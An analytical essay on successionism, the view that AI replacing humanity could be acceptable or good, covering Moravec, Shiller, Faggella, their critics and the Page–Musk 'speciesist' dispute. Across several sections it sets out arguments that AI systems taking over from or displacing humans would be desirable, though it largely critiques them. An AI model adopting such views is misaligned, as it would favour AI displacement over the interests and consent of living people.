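# Successionist values in arguments about AI extinction risk

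## Whether AI will replace humans and whether that would be bad

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity, even if no humans are left. *Alignment and succession* (2026), an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, credits the name to the AI researcher Andrew Critch. The essay opposes the view and describes its holders as few but gaining influence among people close to AI development. Most argument about AI and human extinction concerns how capable AI systems will become, whether anyone can control them, and how soon all this might happen. Someone with successionist values can therefore take part for quite a while, using the same terms as everyone else, before others learn that they do not mind human extinction.

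Two people could both say "AI is not an existential risk" and sign the same open letter against regulating AI, yet expect very different futures. One might be an engineer who thinks today's methods will stall well short of human ability and puts the chance of machines ever running the world below 1%. The other might think machines will almost certainly run the world one day, and look forward to it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes a similar view from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that he was "not as alarmed as many" because he considered future machines "our progeny".

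The word "risk" combines a forecast of how likely an outcome is with a valuation of how good or bad it would be. People don't call a 30% chance of fine weather a risk, because they don't think fine weather is bad. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes a risk as "a prospect that is negatively evaluated", so what counts as a risk depends on an evaluation. An engineer who denies the forecast and an enthusiast who denies the valuation can therefore both say that AI replacing humans is "not a risk", and each statement is true if the speaker's own view is right.

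### Displacement, extinction, succession, catastrophe

Displacement means that AI systems take over the power and resources that humans now hold, whether or not humans survive. Extinction means that no biological human remains alive. Either can happen without the other. An engineered plague could kill everyone without leaving AI in charge, and an AI-run economy could keep eight billion people alive and comfortable. Succession is displacement described as a handover from humanity to its heirs. This description implies some approval, even when it appears in something presented as a forecast. An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of the value that the long-term future could have had, so applying the term requires some view of what is valuable.

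AI could displace humans without a war or even a decision. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) summarizes research on gradual disempowerment, in which the economy, culture and the state drift away from human preferences until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. It also reports three mechanisms from the philosopher Adam Bales: AI systems may dominate people, undermine their power to get what they want, or simply come to play the key role in deciding humanity's future. These are descriptions, but they are easily mixed with a value judgment because most writers on "loss of control" assume that control is good. The paper cites Sven Nyholm's objection that control over others often isn't good, with slavery the obvious example. Someone who expects AIs to be persons may see humans' loss of control over them as emancipation.

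People can also welcome one part of displacement and reject another. *Alignment and succession* distinguishes "control successionism", the view that human judgement should no longer steer the future, from "experiential successionism", the view that a universe containing only AI experience could be as good as ours or better. The paper calls the mildest form of control successionism entirely reasonable, giving the example of incorruptible AI systems doing some of the work of government, but rejects experiential successionism.

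### Why a good succession falls outside Bostrom's definition

Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), but later writers tend to start from the wording in his 2013 paper. There he defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

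If every human died and AI systems replaced us, but the AIs went on to build a civilization full of conscious beings who led excellent lives, no existential catastrophe would have occurred under Bostrom's definition. Earth-originating intelligent life would not have ended. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean that broader category, not the species *Homo sapiens*, and the AIs would be intelligent in the sense given in a footnote, which is being capable of language, science, technology and cumulative culture. The potential for desirable development would also remain, since by stipulation the AIs would be fulfilling it. Bostrom accepts this implication openly. In *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013), he writes that if humans were to "merge or replace ourselves with intelligent machines", that would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though it might be one if the newcomers' quality of life were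 far inferior to ours.

By the same reasoning, the extinction half of the definition does not cover even a takeover in which a machine kills everyone and converts the galaxy into paperclips, because the machine is itself intelligent and comes from Earth, at least if it passes the footnote's test. That future counts as an existential catastrophe only under the other half of the definition, which contains the word "desirable". Bostrom's own example is a rich and capable world where machines without consciousness have replaced biological minds, arguably leaving nobody to enjoy it. He classes this as "flawed realization", where a civilization reaches technological maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, and he says that putting a scenario in that class requires a value judgement. So in nearly every AI scenario people argue about, calling the outcome "existential"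 involves a value judgement.

Other definitions of existential catastrophe also depend on a judgment about what is valuable. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers a version restricted to intelligent and *sentient* life, which would count replacement by a mindless paperclip maximizer as a catastrophe. She also holds that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successor has the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. She adds in a footnote that even a non-sentient AI could take over without catastrophe if it went on to create large numbers of other beings with high welfare. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" refers to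 whatever we care about and want in the world. Successionists and humanists can both accept this definition as written. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend using "extinction risk" when that is what one means, which is good advice that is not widely followed.

An outcome can fall outside the definition of existential risk and still be impermissible. The term concerns the value of the long-term future, and a mass killing can be wrong even if that future goes well. The definition also excludes less than supporters of replacement might hope, because Bostrom allows for moral uncertainty. If we know what will happen and reasonably judge that it *might* be existentially bad, the situation counts as an existential risk. Someone who is sure that machines will replace us, but only 60% sure that their existence would be worth anything, is therefore describing an existential risk.

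### What p(doom) leaves out

The expression "p(doom)" is shorthand for a person's probability that AI ends in disaster, but it doesn't specify what counts as a disaster. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed several well-known estimates together, although they are not estimates of the same thing. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave over 10% for human extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton had given 10% to 20% for AI causing human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given 25% for things going "really, really badly".

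Nathan Barnard complains in *Taboo P(doom)* that two people can give the same probability of doom while one imagines AIs stripping humans for their atoms and the other imagines a slow loss of power in which everybody lives well. A commenter on his post proposed a different split. In "Doom1", everyone dies and is replaced by worthless machines or by nothing. In "Doom2", everyone dies, but machines with moral value spread a rich culture through the universe. Doom2, which the commenter called "maybe not so bad", is the good succession classified as a kind of doom.

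A little arithmetic shows how much one number can conceal. Ignore every disaster except displacement, and write

p(doom) = P(displacement) × P(bad, given displacement).

Suppose the engineer allows a 10% chance of displacement after all and is certain it would be bad. The engineer's p(doom) is then 10%. The enthusiast's is also 10% if they think displacement is 80% likely and give a one in eight chance that it would be bad. A third person who shares the enthusiast's forecast and the engineer's values has a p(doom) of 80%. Sorting these three people by p(doom) groups the engineer with the enthusiast, although they disagree about both how likely displacement is and whether it would be bad. The probability that displacement would be bad can also reflect either factual predictions or values. The enthusiast might say one in eight because they expect seven out of eight likely successors to be conscious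 and thriving, which is a factual guess about AI, or because they do not much care what the successors are like.

Estimates of AI risk can hide disagreements about which outcomes would be bad. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90% to 98% probability of existential catastrophe, if one expects AIs to leave humans the Solar System and keep the rest of the reachable universe. One commenter replied that such a future need not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because AIs descended from human work count as Earth-originating intelligent life. Another said that AI systems are "probably better stewards of the cosmic endowment than people", and that he was therefore worried about doom but, roughly speaking, not about existential risk. His estimates alone would not have revealed that view. In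 *Quick polls on AGI doom*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of 21 respondents thought that humans losing power did not count as doom. Twenty-one volunteers are weak evidence about the wider public, but people who disagree about what the word covers are presumably using it in the same conversations.

### Five positions, and a sixth thing that resembles one of them

| Position | Forecast | Valuation | What would move its holder |
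|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement is unlikely | Low | Often never stated | Evidence about capabilities |
| Likely and bad | High unless people act | Bad | Evidence that control works |
| Likely and good | High | Good | A moral argument |
| Bad but unavoidable | High whatever people do | Bad | A credible way to stop it |
| Good only if the successor has certain properties | Varies | Depends on the successor | Evidence about what AIs are like |

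Resignation to AI replacing humans is easy to mistake for approval, since a person who thinks nothing can be done will oppose few AI projects. It is also easy to fake. Kulveit lists narratives of inevitability among the materials successionist ideologies draw on, and quotes an essay in which Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue that the only real choice is whether to speed up the AI revolution or leave somebody else to start it. That claim is purely a forecast, and a person could make it whether they regretted the outcome or welcomed it.

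The conditional position probably has more adherents than its prominence in the debate suggests. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander (2024) at first thought the gap in values between Larry Page and Elon Musk was unbridgeable, then found he could imagine stories that would put him on either side. In one, AIs with recognizable hopes, art and political squabbles settle the galaxy and remember us fondly. In the other, an unconscious optimizer erases everything, including the records. He would want successors to be conscious, to be distinct individuals, and to care about art, science and philosophy for more than their usefulness. But he would still want humanity to fight a fleet of conscious, cultured aliens that came to kill us for our resources, and he bets that Page would too. He would therefore be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace us by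 force.

People on both sides confuse replacement with gradual, voluntary change into something no longer human. Imagine descendants who edit their genes, later swap failing neurons for hardware, and after thirty generations could not interbreed with us. Bostrom thinks this need not be a catastrophe in any sense, and that permanently ruling it out might be one. In this case people become the successors, whereas in replacement somebody builds the successors separately and humans cease to exist. Welcoming gradual change does not commit a person to accepting replacement, and "we will merge with AI" answers worries about replacement only if we will in fact merge. Alexander doubts that we will, because people have never fused with their swords, cars or laptops, and in chess the human half of a human–computer team was useful for only about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

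One commenter on *Alignment and succession* felt no more attachment to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of AIs, since neither would share his present values or count as "us". That is a fair challenge to anyone who objects to AI succession because of kinship with remote descendants, but it doesn't address the objection that people alive now would die, or lose their say, without having agreed to it. Kulveit describes a related shift in argument, from the claim that some form of succession might someday be desirable to the much stronger claim that the forms likely to arrive if nobody intervenes are good.

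### How a valuation stays hidden, and how to find it

People can hide a valuation by keeping quiet about it. Sigal Samuel, in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, reports from a gathering on AI succession where those present knew that support for it was taboo. The hosts admitted her on the condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name.

A successionist value can also be hidden from the person who holds it. Kulveit argues that people who build AI while knowing the case for danger are under strain, and that they may adopt a story in which replacement is noble or destined without seeing that it appeals because it relieves the strain. He may be right, but this is the hardest sense of "hidden" to establish, and a speaker's own later account is better evidence than an opponent's diagnosis. A commenter on his essay objected that people should answer their opponents' arguments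 before psychologizing them, and that one could write much the same essay about believers in AI safety.

Sometimes a speaker states successionist values openly and listeners miss them. Moravec, for example, called intelligent machines our "progeny" in print. People who assume that human extinction is bad tend to hear "I'm not alarmed" as "it won't happen", and respond by collecting evidence that it will.

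Three questions help in analyzing any argument about AI replacing humans: what each person said about how likely it is, what each said about whether it would be good or bad, and whether they disagree about likelihood, value or both. To answer the third, a reader can imagine that both people accept the same forecast, then that they share the same values instead, and ask each time whether they would still disagree. The forecast has to include what the successors are like and how they came to power. Otherwise, a factual dispute about machine consciousness will look like a disagreement about values. Sometimes both disagreements remain, and sometimes a person has said too little about value to tell.

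The engineer and the enthusiast began by agreeing. If both saw overwhelming evidence that machines will take over, the enthusiast would say that he had been expecting it for years, and the engineer might turn out to be his fiercest opponent.

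## The case for replacement when it is stated openly

Some advocates of AI succession openly say what they want. Hans Moravec has argued since the 1980s that intelligent machines will be our children and that we should be glad when they outgrow us. The philosopher Derek Shiller claims that humanity ought to arrange its own extinction so that artificial beings can lead better lives than ours. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, wants people to work out what sort of AI would deserve to take over. Their reasons differ, and someone could accept one argument while rejecting the others.

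### Moravec's mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec starts from the fact that humans inherit culture as well as genes. Culture has changed faster than genes, especially since the invention of printing, but it still needs biological people to sustain it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he argues, culture will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and our DNA will be "out of a job".

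So far this is a forecast, and a pessimist could accept all of it. Moravec himself wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The case for welcoming this comes from treating the machines as family. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) wrote that they will "share our goals and values" and that we can see them as "children of our minds". Parents expect their children to outlive them, and usually hope the children will do better. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has since used the same image.

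In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview, Charles Platt suggested to Moravec that the machines would eventually bring about our demise. Moravec rejected the word, saying that the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them.

But when children succeed their parents, the parents usually die of old age and there are still humans afterwards. Moravec instead predicted that machines evolving in space would outpace those on Earth, come to want the planet for their own purposes, and carry out a "swift and painless" takeover. Parents who accept that their children will outlive them have not agreed to let their children kill them, even painlessly. People alive at the time would also have human children, who would presumably expect to inherit something too.

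Moravec was also optimistic because he thought that machines with enough computing power could reconstruct past human society atom by atom, and would want to, out of curiosity about their origins. Anyone who believes this has less to fear from extinction, but this second forecast is much more speculative than the first.

Platt also asked about the rights of people who don't want any of this. Moravec said they would "get used to it", and that the free market would let everyone choose, first whether to buy a robot that cleans the house, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, and so on. This is a weak answer about consent, because buying a cleaning robot doesn't mean agreeing to the end of humanity, and people who refuse to buy one are still affected by what their neighbours buy. Moravec came close to conceding this when he told Platt that "progress is inflicted on people".

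### What makes something an heir

An AI doesn't become humanity's heir just because humans made it or because it learned from human culture. Humans would have made the machine that converts the galaxy into paperclips, but few people would feel that their line had continued in it. At a symposium on AI succession in September 2025, a researcher from a major AI company told Sigal Samuel, who wrote about the event for Vox, that it would be okay if humans didn't survive, because AIs had trained on human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. But a paperclip maximizer could read every novel ever written to get better at predicting the people in its way, and still care nothing for human culture.

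Moravec's version is better than this, because his machines share our values. His argument therefore depends on a prediction about what AIs will want, which is one of the main things that people who worry about AI dispute. A defender might reply that parents don't disown children who leave their religion or vote for the other party. That is true, but a child who disagrees with its parents about nearly everything still feels pain, gets lonely and finds some things funny. An AI would have these traits only if its makers managed to build them in or they happened to emerge in training.

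Moravec's own forecast makes the shared values look fragile. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he describes robot-run companies on Earth with human law built into their motivations. They would be "happy to die to ensure their legality", and he expected people to have few qualms about denying them the vote and keeping them in bondage, since their makers could design them to enjoy it. But when a company fails and leaves a division stranded in space, far from voters and taxes, the division redesigns itself and its built-in laws matter less and less. Competition then determines which principles spread.

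He expected decency to survive all this because trustworthy machines would find more partners than cheats would. That may be true among machines, but a good reputation is useful with those who can help you later, and humans on Earth would have little to offer. *The Age of Robots* even includes the possibility that more advanced neighbours will routinely "eat" humans who wait too long to turn themselves into machines, that is, reuse their matter and any useful thoughts.

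Kinship could also be a matter of degree. Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an agent should care about other beings in proportion to how much of the agent's own "pattern" each one carries, where a pattern is roughly the roles, relationships and traits that make someone who they are. The value of an outcome to that agent is

S = Σ cᵢ × wᵢ

where wᵢ is the wellbeing of being i, and cᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, is how connected that being is to the agent. To take some invented numbers, a great-grandchild with a connectedness of 0.1 and a wellbeing of 10 would contribute 1. An ecstatic but very alien AI with a connectedness of 0.001 and a wellbeing of 500 would contribute 0.5. A machine that had no wellbeing would contribute nothing, even if it had memorized your diary.

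Hendrycks gives little credit for information that many others also carry, so an AI that had merely read the internet would hardly count as your heir. But because the formula splits the credit for each piece of information among everyone who has it, it has the awkward result that AIs would get more credit for knowing human culture once there were no humans left to share it.

People can think of AIs as offspring without supporting the replacement of humans. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that creating such beings could make our lives more meaningful. One of his reasons concerns the "collective afterlife", the human-like lives that go on in the universe after we die. A person could accept this argument and still want human descendants.

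### Shiller's argument from the welfare of future generations

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a paper in the journal *Bioethics* (2017), does not rely on kinship. His successors deserve our resources because their lives would go better than ours. The argument runs as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, emotion and creativity.
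2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we ought to, even when our choice changes which beings come to exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and artificial beings could get more wellbeing out of them than humans can.
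5. So once such beings are possible, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to them. This is the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

The first, second and fourth premises are mostly forecasts. The third is the main moral premise, and Shiller supports it by starting from most people's belief that we shouldn't enrich ourselves by doing far greater damage to future generations. Suppose a country burns coal for another century. This changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living in the hotter world would never have existed under a cleaner policy. If their lives are worth living, the coal has not made any of them worse off. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. Most people still think it would be wrong to burn the coal, which suggests that we have reason to care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be.

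Shiller then argues that if we have reason not to lower future wellbeing, we have a similar reason to raise it. The idea that harming people is worse than failing to help them is hard to apply here, because our choices determine which people exist. "Lowering wellbeing" can then only mean choosing a future with less of it over a future with more, which is hard to distinguish from failing to choose the better one. He adds that nearly every large policy has some bad effects in the far future, so we could hardly do anything if harms counted and benefits didn't.

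This also gives him an answer to the objection that merely possible beings have no claims on us. On that view, no AI will suffer from never having existed, so we wrong no one by carrying on as we are. He can reply that the same reasoning would excuse burning the coal. I see no easy way to hold both that climate damage wrongs future people and that we owe nothing to possible AIs.

The objection is stronger when it concerns how much we owe. Giving benefits less weight than harms doesn't help the sceptic much, because Shiller imagines a utopia that might never end, and a small fraction of an enormous benefit can still be enormous. The sceptic needs to argue that there is a limit on what people must give up, however large the benefit to others.

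Shiller's principle includes such a limit, since it applies only when we would lose comparatively little. He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would end by having artificial children instead of natural ones, or by having fewer children in each generation, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He doesn't think anyone should stop people from having natural children. He claims only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", and leaves open whether it would be wrong not to.

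These concessions address much of the worry about consent, but they also change the conclusion. If a few communities keep having children, humans survive, so extinction without force would require almost everyone to agree for generations. Shiller even says we could keep a token number of humans for diversity. His proposal is then closer to "have fewer children and build happy AIs" than to engineered extinction. He may also underestimate how much the people who go along with it would lose. Many people want grandchildren, or want their language or faith to continue, and would lose these even if their last years were comfortable. Shiller compares our attachment to our species to biases in favour of one's own sex or race, but critics would want him to argue for this comparison at greater length.

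He considers three other objections:

- **Imperfection makes lives better.** Shiller replies that we could give artificial beings whatever imperfections are good for them, including gambling problems, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us the ideal amount of misery.
- **We could improve humans instead.** He thinks it would be harder to repair an old design than to start from scratch, and even perfected humans would need food and space.
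- **Humans add to the world's diversity.** Artificial beings could vary much more than we do.

The premise about consciousness is the easiest to doubt, and Shiller doesn't try to prove it. He calls it "very reasonable" to hold that artificial minds are impossible or that we could never know whether we had made one. But he points out that this doesn't answer the moral question. A sceptic who objects only because machines can't feel would have no objection if they could.

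Uncertainty about AI consciousness still affects what people should do. Suppose that AI lives would be twice as good as ours if the AIs were conscious, and worth nothing if they weren't. With a 90% chance of consciousness, replacement would give 1.8 times the expected wellbeing of keeping humans, but it would also carry a 10% chance of leaving a world with nobody in it. Under Bostrom's definition, that gamble could still be an existential risk.

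Shiller acknowledges that readers may take his argument as a reason to reject one of its premises. In a footnote he describes a stronger thesis, that we should also end all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial beings, which he considers about as plausible as his own. Some readers will be more inclined to reject a premise after reading it.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella uses "worthy successor" to mean an AI so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it determine the future. He introduces the *Richard Ngo* episode of his podcast, The Trajectory, as part of a series on the "posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future". The word "deserve" distinguishes his view from enthusiasm for whatever AI companies build.

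His speech at the 2025 symposium, as Samuel reports it in Vox, suggests what would make a successor worthy. He compared consciousness, meaning the capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame that may be the rarest thing in the universe. Humanity carries the torch now, he said, but an AI might carry it much further and create kinds of bliss and value that we can't imagine. He thought it would be small-minded to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". On this account, a successor needs experiences of its own and the ability to spread and enlarge what is valuable, so intelligence alone wouldn't qualify it.

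Someone who accepts Faggella's standard has a reason to worry about AI development. If an AI company built a powerful system that had no experiences, and that system displaced us, what the standard is meant to preserve would be lost. Someone who held this standard and thought that current methods would produce such systems should want the companies to stop, and might want it more urgently than someone who cared only about the next few decades.

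Faggella treats the decision to build such an AI as a political one. On the London Futurists podcast, he discussed the "Political Singularity", his term for the moment when the public realizes that the most important question is whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers and, if so, under what conditions. In *The International Governance of AI: We Unite or We Fight*, published on the site of his company, Emerj, he predicts that within 15 to 40 years the struggle for power over AI will be about who determines the course of intelligence itself. His Lifeboat Foundation biography describes the aim as creating a worthy successor "through responsible AI development". None of this amounts to a detailed policy, and almost nobody would reject the view that TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* attributes to him, that there should be the right amount of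 AI regulation.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec calls freely growing superintelligence "too dangerous for Earth" and proposes that anyone who wants to become a superintelligence should give up their legal status as a human and leave the planet. He also wanted anti-trust rules to break up robot companies that grew too large, and other companies to police any that went rogue. A person can therefore look forward to machine descendants inheriting the universe and still support strict controls on AI, so support for regulation doesn't show that someone wants humans to remain in charge forever.

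### Critics and replies in 2026

Samuel's main objection in Vox is to the idea that AIs could be more valuable than humans from some cosmic point of view. She replies that value is "always value to someone", and that humans are valuable to humans.

This is a good challenge to Faggella's talk of cosmic questions, but a weaker one to Shiller's argument. Shiller compares how well lives go for those who live them, and an AI's happy life would be valuable to the AI. To answer him, Samuel would need to add that we may give our own kind priority over beings who would be better off. Many people believe that, but it doesn't follow from the claim that all value is value to someone.

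Samuel also concedes that humans have always changed themselves, and she thinks it naive to defend humanity by listing fixed traits that make us special. She wants a new humanism for deciding which changes to embrace and which to refuse. Her claim that successionism is "not a fringe view" is less convincing. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, but their attendance doesn't show that they agreed with successionism. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, spoke there in favour of keeping AI as a tool, and Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him.

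The blogger who credited Andrew Critch with the name "successionism" objects to the way successionists reason about value. He imagines someone offering to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that have more of whatever you like about forests, such as greenness and birdsong. You would feel that something had gone wrong even if you couldn't say what the list left out. He thinks the same happens when people choose a single word for what matters and then maximize it. For example, on one mathematical definition of complexity, random noise is the most complex thing possible. He accuses Faggella of avoiding the problem by inventing a word, "potentia".

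In the forum discussion that followed in July 2026, one commenter complained that the plastic gave the parable an unfair advantage. He described a better forest, with trees the size of redwoods, walkways between them, glowing mushrooms to light the paths at night, and no ticks or mosquitoes. He wouldn't want it to replace every forest on Earth, but he would happily swap some poor ones for it. He then imagined someone who has known a future AI for years, finds it wiser and kinder than any child they might have, and decides to let it continue as their descendant. He asked why anyone who expects to agree with that person in fifty years, without having been tricked, shouldn't agree now.

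One answer is that you can agree now about what would be good if AIs turn out like that, and wait to see whether they do. The example also involves one person choosing an heir for themselves, which is very different from choosing one for everybody. Still, it shows that a successionist doesn't have to maximize an abstraction. Another commenter defended Faggella similarly, reading him as asking what kind of process should shape the future, without assuming that AIs must replace humans.

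The blogger proposes that people may defend themselves and their lineage without justifying it in objective terms, even if somebody has "proved" that something else would be better. The first commenter thought this self-defeating, because if everyone may pursue what they want, AI companies may build what they want, and the resulting AIs may take the universe. He is right that the principle wouldn't stop a stronger party. But a proof that humans matter most wouldn't stop one either, so his objection is no reason to prefer the successionist's theory of value.

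A third commenter felt no more attachment to humans 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of AIs. He was asked, more bluntly, whether he would toss a coin if he had to choose between having a baby and having a robot. He replied that he didn't plan to have children, because he would rather spend the time on other things, including robots. But he didn't think today's robots were generally better than babies, or that they were conscious.

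## Larry Page, Elon Musk and the word speciesist

Moravec, Shiller and Faggella published their arguments, but the most famous remark in favour of AI succession was made during an argument at a party about ten years ago, when Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "speciesist". Page is not known to have described the argument publicly. Most accounts come from Musk, who had reasons to tell the story and has told it in interviews, in a lawsuit and under oath.

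### What each source reports

The earliest account is by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), who was there. In *Life 3.0*, he writes that he ran into Page on 18 July 2015 at a party that Musk and his then wife were giving in Napa Valley. Over dinner they discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, which Page considered a red herring. Later, after cocktails, Page and Musk argued about AI into the early hours while a growing circle of guests listened.

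According to Tegmark, Page believed that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that if we let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them, the outcome is almost certain to be good. He thought life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. Musk kept asking him for details, such as why he was so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything we care about. At times Page called Musk "specieist", which Tegmark explains as treating some life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon.

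Tegmark is the most valuable witness because he heard this himself. He isn't neutral, since he co-founded an institute that promotes AI safety research, and Musk had pledged money for such research at its conference that January. But he writes warmly about Page and treats Page's position as one that people should take seriously. He paraphrases almost everything Page said. The phrase "natural and desirable" comes from Tegmark's definition of "digital utopianism", his name for the view Page was defending, and he doesn't present it as a quotation.

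Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk came out in September 2023. In an extract, *The control key* (2023), Musk and Page argue at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. Musk warns that AI systems may replace humans unless people build in safeguards. According to the summary in Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, Page then asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence. Musk calls human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe, Page calls him "specist", and Musk replies, "Well yes, I am pro-human." In Isaacson's account, Page also asks why consciousness would be any less valuable in a machine.

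Business Today's *Larry Page once wanted Elon Musk to inherit his billions* describes Isaacson's account of these arguments as Musk's recollection. Musk's *Complaint* (2024), which opened his first lawsuit against the AI company OpenAI, describes nearly the same scene and gives the same year. As in the biography, Page answers that replacement would merely "be the next stage of evolution". Musk's lawyers filed the complaint five months after the biography appeared and seem to have borrowed its wording, so it adds little independent evidence.

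*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), the New York Times version published in December 2023, places the argument beside a fire pit at a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday, in July 2015. Page, who has a vocal cord ailment, described his utopia in a whisper. He said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that in that case we were doomed. Page insisted that people should pursue this future anyway, and finally called Musk a "specieist". The reporters interviewed more than 80 people, including two who had been at the party, so they didn't depend on Musk alone. But they don't say who remembered which line, and Tegmark could have been one of the two guests.

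Musk told the story under oath on 28 April 2026, as the first witness in the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI in Oakland, California. He testified that Page had predicted an AI utopia at a meeting in 2015 and had called him a "specieist" when he worried about the risks (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He told the jury that he found Page's stance "insane" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

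### 2013 or 2015

Tegmark and the Times clearly describe the same evening, with the same month, pool and crowd of listeners. Isaacson puts it two years earlier. The two men may have had the argument twice, since Musk says he often raised AI when he stayed at Page's house. It seems more likely that Isaacson got the year wrong or Musk misremembered it, because Tegmark gives an exact date. Musk has given both years, 2013 in his complaint and 2015 on the witness stand.

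The year affects what the quarrel can explain. Google's purchase of DeepMind, then the leading AI start-up, became public in January 2014. If Page insulted Musk in 2013, the insult would help explain why Musk tried to stop the sale and told DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis that Page shouldn't control the future of AI. If it happened in July 2015, Google already owned DeepMind, and the insult came a few weeks before the dinner with Sam Altman that led to OpenAI. Musk's claim in court that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" depends on the later date.

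Musk's claim that he founded OpenAI because Page didn't care whether humanity survived helped his case, since he was arguing that Altman and others had betrayed a charity set up to protect humanity. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk's complaint was "sour grapes" after he lost a power struggle, and that he had really cared about beating Google. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict isn't evidence of whether Musk was right about Page.

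Musk has also explained the end of the friendship differently. On a November 2023 podcast quoted in *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023), he said the key moment was when he recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google. The recruitment and the disagreement about humanity's future could both have contributed.

Page almost certainly used the word "speciesist". Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that "there were witnesses", according to LifeSiteNews' *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to create a 'digital god'* (2023), and Tegmark had published his account as a witness six years earlier. The other remarks attributed to Page are less certain, and later accounts state some of them more firmly than earlier ones did. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes "sentimental nonsense" as Page's reported view of efforts to protect human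 consciousness, but the phrase is Isaacson's description of what Page thought. A Wall Street Journal essay, quoted at length in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, combines Tegmark's account with the idea of letting the best minds win, and moves the conversation to 2017, the year Tegmark's book was published.

### Forecasts and valuations in the reported remarks

| Reported remark | Speaker and source | Kind of claim |
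|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, AI might replace humans | Musk, in Musk's complaint | Forecast |
| Humans will merge with machines | Page, in Metz and colleagues | Forecast |
| Many intelligences will compete and the best will win | Page, in Metz and colleagues | Forecast, if "best" means strongest |
| Life can spread through the galaxy only in digital form | Page, in Tegmark | Forecast |
| Life should spread through the galaxy | Page, in Tegmark | Valuation |
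| Digital life is the natural and desirable next step | Page, in Tegmark | Valuation |
| If we leave digital minds free, the outcome will almost certainly be good | Page, in Tegmark | Both |
| Why would it matter if machines surpassed us? | Page, in Fox Business | Valuation, put as a question |
| Human consciousness is a precious flicker of light | Musk, in Fox Business | Valuation |

In Isaacson's version, Musk makes a prediction and Page asks why it would matter if it came true, which changes the subject from forecasts to values. Technical knowledge couldn't answer that question, so Musk responds with a claim about the value of consciousness. Page offers his line about the next stage of evolution as a reason not to mind, although it sounds like another forecast. It is a weak reason on its own, because smallpox also evolved and people were right to eradicate it.

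The Times version has the same ambiguity, in the word "best." "The best would win" could mean that whoever is best at getting resources will get them, which is a forecast and close to a tautology. It could also mean that the winners will be the ones most worth having, which is a value judgment, and Page would then need to explain why winning shows worth. Someone who believed smarter minds are also morally better could connect the two meanings, but nobody reports Page saying that. The Wall Street Journal essayist thinks people who talk this way are simply repeating that might makes right.

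Tegmark's version has more factual disagreement in it. Musk asks for evidence when he questions why digital life wouldn't destroy everything we care about, and he asks as if Page cared about the same things. Tegmark writes that Page feared a military takeover of AI and feared that paranoia would delay the digital utopia. So Page cared how things turned out, and part of the quarrel was a factual dispute about whether powerful machines would be dangerous if left free.

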